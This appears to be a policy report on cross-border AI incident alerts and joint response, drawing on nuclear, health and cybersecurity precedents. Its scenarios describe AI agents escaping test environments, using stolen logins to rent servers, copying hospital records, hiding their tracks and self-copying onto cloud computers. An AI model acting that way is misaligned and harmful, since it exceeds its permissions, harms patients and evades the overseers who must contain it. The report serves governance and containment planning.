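Domestic reporting rules alert only one government to an incident. Others find out only if that government or the developer tells them. In the Medicare case, the Australian prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent its email. Governments can avoid such delays by agreeing beforehand who contacts whom, about what and how fast. The United States and China promised in September 2026 to set up a channel of this kind for AI incidents. Governments have decades of experience with similar systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.

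### What an alert needs

In the hypothetical water case, an AI agent built in one country uses an unknown flaw to enter a utility in another. Suppose the developer has just told its own government. Whether the government of the utility's country gets a useful warning depends on six things.

The first is a trigger, a rule for which events call for an alert. Without one, a duty officer has to make a diplomatic decision, and the safest choice for the officer's career is to wait for more facts.

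The alert also needs a named contact, an office staffed at all hours by people who know how to reach the utility. In 1995 Norway notified Russia and other countries weeks before launching a research rocket. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

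An agreed message format lets the sender write quickly and the recipient find the important facts. Besides the facts that any victim needs, a first message should state whether the agent is still active and separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect. It can leave out the attack code. Governments that work in different languages also need agreed translations of terms such as "control incident".

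Authentication lets the recipient check who sent the message, for example by calling back on a number the two governments exchanged earlier. Without this check, a criminal could use a cloned voice and a false alert to persuade a utility to shut down or let a stranger into its network. But authentication does not prove that what a government says in its message is true.

A deadline needs a clear starting point, such as the moment officials first have good reason to suspect that an agent has crossed a border. If the deadline is short, the first message will be incomplete, so the sender must also promise updates.

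Finally, the recipient should send an agreed first reply that confirms receipt and names the person in charge. Otherwise the sender can't tell whether the other side is working on the problem, doubts the warning or never saw it. The two governments could agree that sending an alert or a reply is not an admission of blame.

### The nuclear convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation. The delay led governments to adopt the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

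The Convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and then details such as the cause, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps. Each country names a contact point that is always available, and must respond promptly when an affected country asks for more information.

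Three features would carry over well to AI. The duty to warn can begin before any harm occurs. The sender may give an "assumed" cause, so officials don't have to finish an investigation first. The duty falls on the government, even if a private company runs the reactor.

The Convention's weaknesses would carry over too. It requires governments to give notice "forthwith" but sets no specific deadline, lets each government judge for itself whether a release could matter abroad, and has no penalty for failing to notify. Governments can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced its probable origin to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility and no government ever reported an accident. The amounts were too small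 to harm people elsewhere in Europe, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

At least other countries could detect the ruthenium and estimate where it came from. The traces an AI agent leaves on its victim's computers may not identify the developer. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but didn't know whose it was. A government that stays silent about an AI incident therefore runs less risk of exposure than one that hides a radioactive release.

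### Four questions from public health

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, address the harder problem of deciding which events countries must report. Until 2005 they listed only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, it was not on the list, and China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. A fixed list of AI incidents would have the same problem, because it would be based on past failures and miss new kinds.

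Governments replaced the old list with a general test, though a few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. For other events, officials answer four questions, and the country must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes. The country has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notification.

The questions need some changes for AI. The table applies them to the water case, in which an engineer happened to cut the connection before the agent changed anything.

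| Health question | AI version | Water case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Did the agent do serious harm, or could it have done so if nobody had stopped it? | Yes. It did no harm but could have disrupted the water supply |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the agent do something its operator did not intend, or use a method that defenders did not know? | Yes, both |
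| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the same agent, or another using the same method, reach systems in other countries? | Yes. Utilities in forty countries use the controller |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might another government mistake the event for an attack, or respond with sanctions or a ban? | Perhaps, depending on relations between the countries |

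With at least three yeses, the developer's government would have to send an alert even though the event was a near miss. The Medicare breach would also qualify. The Australian government thought the information was not very sensitive, so the first answer might be no, but the agent acted unexpectedly and had already crossed a border.

However, this version may catch too many incidents. Almost every control incident is unexpected, so the answer to the second question will nearly always be yes, and only one more yes is needed. Officials could also answer yes to the third question almost automatically, because developers sell the same models in many countries. They could instead answer yes only when investigators can name a likely route to another country, such as a shared flaw or an agent that is still running. Without such a limit, governments might send so many alerts that recipients stop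 reading them.

The Health Regulations also let the WHO ask a government about unofficial reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. An AI channel could give each government the same right to ask questions. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a foreign government could have asked Washington whether an American developer was running agents that fitted the description. OpenAI might then have searched its records sooner.

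### Why governments notify late

Sometimes a government doesn't know that anything has happened. Investigators believe that West Africa's Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but health workers did not identify the disease until March 2014. Similarly, an AI developer might discover a break-in months later, or know about it and tell nobody. Even with a channel between the US and Australian governments, US officials could not have warned Australia about Medicare in July 2026 unless OpenAI had first noticed what its agent had done and told them.

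Officials may also hold bad news back from their superiors or the public, and a national contact can't pass on what people lower down are afraid to report. The WHO learned of the outbreak that became COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a notice published in Wuhan, and asked China about it the next day. China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allowed. That same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by then, but the sequence became public only on 11 January.

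Governments also fear that reporting a problem will hurt them. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. A government that reports an accident with an AI model developed in its country might similarly expect foreign customers to stop using the model and regulators to ban it.

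An example with invented numbers shows how much this fear matters. Suppose an alert costs the recipient $1 million to investigate and saves it $100 million if the threat is real. The recipient then benefits from hearing about any threat with more than a 1% chance of being real. The sender expects to lose $10 million in sales and reputation by sending the alert, but would avoid $50 million in retaliation if the threat is real, so it gains only when the chance is above 20%. If both countries' costs and benefits count, the right threshold is about 7%, so the sender keeps quiet about threats between 7% and 20% that are worth reporting. If other countries promised not to punish early warnings and this cut the sender's loss to $2 million, its threshold would fall to 4%.

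### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration ended without a second round. Biden and Xi did affirm in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

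AI returned to the agenda at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that China was interested because the United States was ahead, and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance".

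In September, the United States and China held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but the two countries had held AI dialogue before. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue in New York. Days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

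The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The Chinese wording is in the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
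| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one | The same |

The two governments agree on the substance, including that the channel did not yet exist. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. This could cause confusion in an alert, since a Chinese officer might not expect an "SI incident" to mean a chatbot that had filled in visa forms.

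Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear how serious an event must be to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. "AI incident" could cover an escaped agent, a cyberattack by criminals using AI, or a military system that fires by mistake. It might exclude an accident that stays inside a developer's network, where an early warning would be most useful.

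It was also unclear which Chinese body was in charge. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese authorities without naming them (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026)). On 28 September, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had said that China was willing to keep up the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

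The trade negotiators have direct access to both leaders, which helps them secure a promise. But the Treasury and China's trade team do not investigate hacked computers, so they would have to hand the channel to people who do. If the channel stays within the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt it, much as the US–UK technology deal was suspended over trade disputes in 2025.

### What happened in November

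玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a fairly detailed agenda for the US–China channel and warned that it must not remain a verbal promise. The two sides would first settle what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The agenda covers three of the six parts of an alert and adds consequences for failing to report, which neither government has publicly offered to accept.

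Bessent gave the fullest American description in a New York speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to "serious incidents", a qualification that appears in neither September text. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

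Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI risks and for human control, but does not mention the incident channel. Trump told Xi that while the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

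The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. China's account supports the general principle of human control but does not mention military decisions, so the evidence for a military agreement is Bessent's description.

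BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim is best treated as unconfirmed because better sources do not support it. The phrase appears neither in the Chinese account nor in Bessent's remarks the next day, although Bessent was listing the trip's achievements and had good reason to mention it. BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce, whereas a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said they were expected to decide its future at their December meeting in Miami.

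There is also no public confirmation that the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. It was still due on 17 November, and a week later *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), described it as scheduled for November without reporting that it had happened. Officials might have met privately, or they might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The two militaries, by contrast, announced their meetings. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

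The governments also have not announced any staff for the AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would run it or what would follow an alert. Some of these details may be secret for good reasons, since a published telephone number would attract false calls, but a government can disclose that a duty office exists without saying how to reach it.

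| Part of an alert | Nuclear convention | Health Regulations | US–China channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could affect safety in another country | Two yeses to four questions, or a listed disease | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", with no definition |
| Contact | Available at all times | Available at all times | None announced |
| Format | A list of facts to send | A list of facts to send | None announced |
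| Authentication | Registered users of a secure IAEA website | Registered national contacts | None announced |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after an assessment that may take 48 | "Prompt" warnings, according to Bessent |
| First reply | Prompt answers to requests for information | 24 hours to answer a WHO enquiry | None announced |

### How crisis hotlines have worked

Reporters compared the new channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963 because diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a pair of teleprinters, though it was nicknamed the "red telephone". Written messages gave each side time to translate carefully, and operators sent test messages every hour. The leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain their fleets' movements. In 1971 the two governments promised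 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. An AI channel needs a similar promise, covering events that neither government ordered.

The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. The two defence ministries opened a direct telephone link in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that an American call had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere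 for a conversation.

The technology worked in these cases, but Chinese officials did not want to talk or lacked permission. A Chinese officer may need approval from party leaders before saying anything in a crisis, and those leaders may not have decided what to say. Beijing has also suspended military contacts to show displeasure. It suspended several in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Some Chinese strategists argue that crisis hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near China by making the consequences easier to manage.

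Calls have helped when both sides saw a reason to talk. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. American intelligence had suggested that China feared an attack. The two officers already knew each other, and Milley made the first call before any crisis had begun.

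An AI accident might be easier to discuss than a collision near Hainan because it need not involve a territorial dispute, but it could be harder if it affected a military network. In September the two countries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible. Wu quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that those contacts have continued, with maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The AI channel could also hold regular meetings, so that the people handling the first real alert already know each other.

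### Is a channel worth having?

Supporters of these warnings mainly want to stop governments from mistaking accidents for attacks. Suppose an American company's agent escapes a test and enters the network of a Chinese port. Chinese investigators trace it to servers in Virginia and see it copying files and hiding its tracks, as a spy would. They may not believe a later American explanation, especially if it comes after an accusation. An alert within hours, with the agent's start time and the addresses it used, would give the investigators claims to check. If the agent then stopped when the Americans said it would, that would be further evidence of an accident.

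A channel can also give the recipient more time to respond. An agent that was still active could have done a lot of damage in the weeks before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. The recipient can disconnect a computer or search its logs for a particular address without trusting the sender's motives.

Sceptics worry that a government that has deliberately hacked a rival could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Authentication would not expose the lie, since the message would come from the right office. But governments can already tell this lie in public, and a private message that commits the sender to times, places and a model's name gives investigators more to disprove. The recipient should test the alert's claims and keep its right to respond.

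False alarms could do more damage than sending no alert. If China received fifty vague warnings a year and none mattered, its duty officers would have good reason to ignore the next one. An urgent but mistaken alert about an attack on a power grid could also make both militaries more nervous. Governments can reduce these risks by stating how urgent each alert is and how confident they are in it, and by promptly withdrawing mistaken ones. They also need a routine way to ask each other questions without declaring an emergency.

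The opposite failure is silence, which is more likely between Washington and Beijing, judging by the hotline record. A channel might even make silence more dangerous if officials take it as proof that the other side has nothing to report. Regular test messages would show whether somebody is listening, but not whether that person has permission to answer in a crisis. To ensure that they do, the leaders would have to approve a basic first reply in advance. A reply such as "Received, investigating, next message in six hours" would reveal almost nothing and could prevent a rash decision.

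A government that sends an alert also reveals to a rival that a developer lost control of its agent, and perhaps that an unreleased model has a new skill. A warning about a flaw in the Chinese port's software would help that port, but it could expose an American port that runs the same software. The sender can often withhold the method and share only the signs of intrusion, though a skilled analyst may work out the method from them. Both governments will therefore be more willing to report accidents that have already reached the other country than near misses inside their own laboratories.

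This makes it hard to get early warnings from a channel between rivals, and it supports Abiri's main criticism, that the channel works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri still calls it a good first step, and wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An alert channel is easier for him to accept because it does not slow any developer down.

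The remaining objection is that a symbolic channel lets leaders claim progress while they keep competing. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. Rivals can compete and still warn each other, as Washington and Moscow did. But leaders get political credit for an announcement immediately, whereas a duty office costs money and brings them credit only in a crisis that may never come. Both governments could answer the objection with little effort by announcing that the channel had passed a test.

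### Pilots outside the US–China channel

A channel between two governments leaves out all the others, including Australia's, whose Medicare portal an American AI agent entered. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports across borders. The pilot would cover user reports and near misses.

Collecting reports of near misses is as useful internationally as it is within a country. User reports can help because users may notice a problem before the developer does, or when the developer has reasons to keep quiet. But many users will mistake an ordinary bug or a human hacker for an AI incident, so someone must check their reports before passing them on.

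These reports suit a slower system than an emergency hotline. If routine reports and emergencies shared an inbox, an urgent warning could sit unread, as OpenAI's email did in Australia.

Singapore is well placed to host such a pilot. It ran much of the Network's joint testing, it trades heavily with both the United States and China, and few governments would see it as a competitor in frontier AI. A voluntary scheme can also start before Washington and Beijing agree on definitions. But the countries with the most incidents to report may choose not to join. Participants would then mostly exchange reports from victims, with few of the developers' logs needed to explain what happened.

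Finland and Norway, which led the September call for control of frontier AI, are pursuing their own expert process. Experts can work on technical questions that leaders have no time for, such as how to word the trigger for an alert and what the alert must contain. IAEA experts did this kind of work before Chernobyl. An expert group can't make a government send an alert, but it could write a one-page form and test it on the incidents of 2026. If officials in Helsinki, Singapore and Canberra applied the same trigger to the Medicare breach and reached different answers, they would know which words to change before an emergency.

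## Responding together to a cross-border incident

After a government is alerted that an AI agent has crossed its border, officials still have to stop the agent, find its other victims and save the evidence. Much of what they need is in countries where they have no authority.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased agent on a medical research task over a weekend. The agent escapes its test environment, finds the login for someone's cloud account and uses it to rent forty servers from a hosting company near Amsterdam. From there it enters the records system of a hospital group in Recife, Brazil, and starts copying scans. The model keeps running in California and sends instructions to programs on the Dutch servers.

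At hour 3, a technician in Recife sees records leaving for a Dutch address. The hospital disconnects its own machines, which it can do without anyone's permission, and cancels the morning's scans. It also calls CERT.br, Brazil's national response team for computer attacks, which can advise and pass on warnings but can't give orders to a company abroad. CERT.br writes to the hosting company and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Everyone assumes that the attacker is a criminal. The hosting company knows whose account is paying for the servers, but privacy law limits what it can tell a foreign hospital. The developer could explain what is happening, but it hasn't noticed the escape.

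At hour 6, an employee of the hosting company reads the message and suspends the forty servers, as the company's contract with customers allows. By hour 8, the agent has rented more from a second company. Staff there see that the new servers take instructions from an address in California and phone the developer, whose engineers stop the test at hour 11. The engineers could have stopped it from the first minute. If they had refused, neither Brazil nor the Netherlands could have compelled them that day. The US government might have been able to, since in June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, but officials would have needed time to work out whether those controls cover an escaped test. The European Commission has emergency powers over models on the EU market, but lawyers disagree about whether those powers apply to an unreleased model.

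The developer finds from its logs that the agent also entered clinics in Chile and Portugal, which haven't noticed the intrusion. It is free to warn them at once, but its lawyers want to approve the wording first, so the clinics aren't told until hour 30. Brazilian law gives the hospital three working days to notify the data protection authority and the affected patients, but only the developer knows which records the agent copied.

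The first hosting company normally erases suspended servers after 48 hours. Brazil, the Netherlands and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members maintain 24-hour contact points. Brazil can use the treaty to ask the Netherlands to preserve the data for at least 60 days. Getting a copy requires a second request, which often takes months. Because the treaty is for investigating crimes, a Dutch official may also ask whom the Brazilian prosecutor suspects and of what, which is hard to answer if an agent acted on its own. The developer can voluntarily hand over its own test logs, which would be quicker.

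*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the lack of standard procedures for cross-border enforcement among the gaps in AI governance. It proposes common rules for joint investigations and evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention. China and Russia never joined that convention, so an arrangement that included them would need a different legal basis.

By day 4 the hospital wants to reconnect its systems. It has backups, but it needs the developer to tell it what the agent changed and whether the agent left any programs behind. The developer wants to restart its test, and no government clearly has the power to make it wait until the hospital is safe. Restarting early is dangerous, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped again in July 2026.

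In the review after the incident, each country can question people on its own territory, but nobody can question everyone involved. Under civil aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer send representatives who see the evidence. No treaty sets up a similar arrangement for AI, but if one did, Brazil would lead this investigation and American and Dutch investigators would take part.

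In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. The phone call to California would not end this incident, because the copy would keep running after the developer stopped its test. Hosting companies would have to find and shut down every copy, and a government might need the power to order them to do so.

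### What the US guidance would change

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 would speed up several of these steps. In the preparation stage, developers decide how they will respond to defined scenarios, agree on how to score an incident's severity, run drills and build ways to stop an agent quickly. The second hosting company could have used the guidance's channel for outside reports at hour 8, but CERT.br could not have used it at hour 3 because it did not know which developer to contact.

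In the response stage, developers preserve and analyse the evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. In the recovery stage, they verify and strengthen containment before they let agents run again. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want written "shut down policies" and more executive involvement in decisions to pause or restart a project. This could help foreign responders, who may need to reach someone with the authority to stop a test outside office hours. It could also slow them down if only an executive may order a shutdown, so a good policy would let the engineer on duty stop a run but require executives to approve the restart.

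Under the guidance, developers should also work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. The hospital in Recife would benefit from both the firms' greater experience of rebuilding hacked networks and the research groups' greater knowledge of how AI agents behave.

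Another criticism is that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed" (Parnes, 2026, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). Because the guidance is voluntary, the hospital in the invented case could not use it to demand logs, technical help or payment for the cancelled scans. A defender could reply that a technical manual is the wrong place to settle compensation, and that better containment would spare future victims. Still, the hospital depends on the developer's goodwill at almost every stage.

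### When anyone can download the model

Only the model's developer could have ended the Recife incident with a single command, and it could not have done so if the model had been open-weight. Suppose a small Dutch company had downloaded an open-weight model months earlier and built the agent on it. The model's developer would have no logs of what the agent did and no way to stop it. It could take the files off its own website, but people who already had them could keep using and sharing them. If 50,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them agreed to delete it, 500 people would still have it.

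Responders would have to act on the systems and people around the model, rather than the model itself. Hosting companies can suspend servers, software makers can repair the flaws that the agent uses, and police can look for whoever is running it. But no cloud company could cut off a program like the Toronto researchers' worm, which used models on local computers.

Open weights also help the defenders. CERT.br could run the same model in its own laboratory, watch how it attacks and write rules for detecting it, without asking the developer. It could do this with an unreleased closed model only if the developer gave it access.

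### How cybersecurity teams work across borders

Computer security teams have faced similar problems since 1988, when the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the first national response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Other teams followed, but when another worm spread in October 1989, differences in language, time zone and working practice kept them from helping each other effectively. The teams founded an association, FIRST, the next year. It now has several hundred member teams but no authority over them. Existing members vouch for new ones, so a Brazilian analyst who phones a Dutch team at night is more likely to reach someone willing to act.

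The EU has two networks of its own. The CSIRTs Network lets national response teams exchange technical information, such as the addresses an attacker is using. EU-CyCLONe, which began in 2020 and has had a basis in EU law since 2023, links the officials who manage large cyber crises, assess their effects and prepare decisions for ministers. In the Recife case, the Dutch team could warn its Portuguese counterpart through the CSIRTs Network within minutes. To reach the Chilean clinics, it would have to rely on FIRST or a personal contact.

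The WannaCry attack of May 2017 tested these arrangements. The program locked the files on infected computers, demanded payment and spread by itself to more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. On the day the attack began, Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. Most copies then stopped spreading because they were written to shut down if they could reach the address. European response teams used their joint procedures in a real incident for the first time, and teams in many countries shared the technical details.

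The attack also exposed weaknesses that no network could fix. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The British health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally, and the National Audit Office later found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Hutchins was also lucky that every copy of WannaCry had the same off switch, whereas a downloaded AI model has none.

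These networks depend on trust, which political conflict can undermine. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. An AI response network built on FIRST would have the same gaps in its membership.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) concludes from nuclear safety, public health and cybersecurity that governments have to decide before a crisis who will bring the responders together and who will raise the alarm. In the United States, for example, each critical sector has a lead federal agency that brings companies together through permanent channels. The paper adds that AI arrangements can't wait for agreement about which threats matter most. The response to WannaCry supports this point, because the teams that shared technical details did not need to agree on who was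 behind the attack.

### Microsoft's proposals and the alternatives

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a plan published on 8 December 2026, would extend many of these practices to AI. It asks countries to prepare together for severe incidents by agreeing on compatible classifications and a common set of facts for incident reports, naming national contact points, and holding cross-border exercises. Countries would also set up secure channels for notification and response, using existing arrangements where possible.

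Microsoft also wants governments to accept each other's tests of frontier models if the requirements and methods are equivalent. Cloud companies in different countries would follow the same minimum rules for checking who rents large amounts of computing power and monitoring for signs of stolen accounts. Such checks might have caught the agent in the invented case when it used someone else's login, although forty servers may be too few to attract attention. For the riskiest systems, Microsoft proposes a "safety brake" outside the model that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity.

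Microsoft has a commercial interest in much of this. It rents out computing power, sells security software and owns a large stake in OpenAI. A big cloud company can absorb the cost of customer checks more easily than a small competitor, and governments preparing for AI incidents may buy Microsoft's security products. But some of its ideas would limit its own business. Brad Smith, its president, wants Congress to let the US government halt the release of dangerous frontier models. He also said that by 2029 or 2030 the most advanced computing might belong in a national laboratory "rather than at a company like Microsoft" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*).

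Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from mandatory government testing, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. The exemption leaves a serious gap, because those models would be the hardest for responders to deal with after release. The best defence of it is that open-weight models usually trail the leading closed ones by some months. By the time an open-weight model came out, governments would have tested closed models with similar abilities, and they could use the delay to strengthen the systems at risk, as Microsoft recommends. This defence fails if an open-weight developer reaches the frontier first.

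Researchers and policy institutes have made narrower proposals. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a common definition and deadline. Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements now, so that they could adopt them after a crisis.

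| Proposal | When countries would act together | What they would prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A severe incident crosses a border | Contacts, common report fields, secure channels and exercises |
| Gomez and colleagues | At once if a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, someone steals its weights or its developer loses control; otherwise depending on severity and spread | A flowchart that sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard" |
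| GCSP | An event is on a list that includes stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant loss of control | A standard definition and a reporting window of about 72 hours |
| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | AI misuse crosses a border | Standard procedures for sharing information, investigating and collecting evidence |
| Chatham House | A crisis makes agreement possible, or falls within an existing institution's mandate | Draft treaties, and protocols from bodies such as the UN's technology office |

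Microsoft's list best covers the practical needs of the Recife case, while the criteria by Gomez and colleagues make it clearest when a response should start. Under these criteria, the Recife incident would qualify for escalation as soon as people knew that the developer had lost control, regardless of the harm so far. A trial on ten real and adapted incidents classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria also let officials assess a series of small incidents with a shared cause as a single incident. Several of the 2026 break-ins looked minor separately, and this rule might have drawn attention to them sooner.

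The 72-hour window is too long when an agent is still active. In the invented case, a developer could wait until the Dutch servers were blank and still report on time. Chatham House accepts a much longer delay for treaties because it expects little agreement before a crisis. But institutions could act now on its suggestion to write protocols within their existing mandates. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, already has crisis arrangements it could extend to AI.

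China's politics may be a bigger obstacle to a joint response than its plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that Chinese, European and American approaches are converging on risk assessments based on capabilities, graded responses and rapid incident reports. Similar plans would make it easier to write a common form for reporting incidents, but they don't show that officials would use it with a rival.

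### Would a joint response help?

The strongest reason to respond jointly is speed. If the first hosting company had been able to recognise the traffic and had kept a phone number for the developer's duty engineer, the Recife test could have ended at hour 6, before the agent rented more servers. Countries without frontier developers also need expertise from abroad, because their response teams may never have seen an escaped agent.

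Mengesha and colleagues offer early evidence on which capabilities governments should prepare. They wrote scenarios for biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power, then rated how much different government capabilities would help. International joint action ranked near the top under most of the strategies they considered. When they counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome, containing a deployed model came first, in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions, which had also ranked near the top, fell to 4%. This suggests that coordination is often useful but rarely stops a dangerous system unless someone can also shut it down. The researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and they put little weight on the exact ranking.

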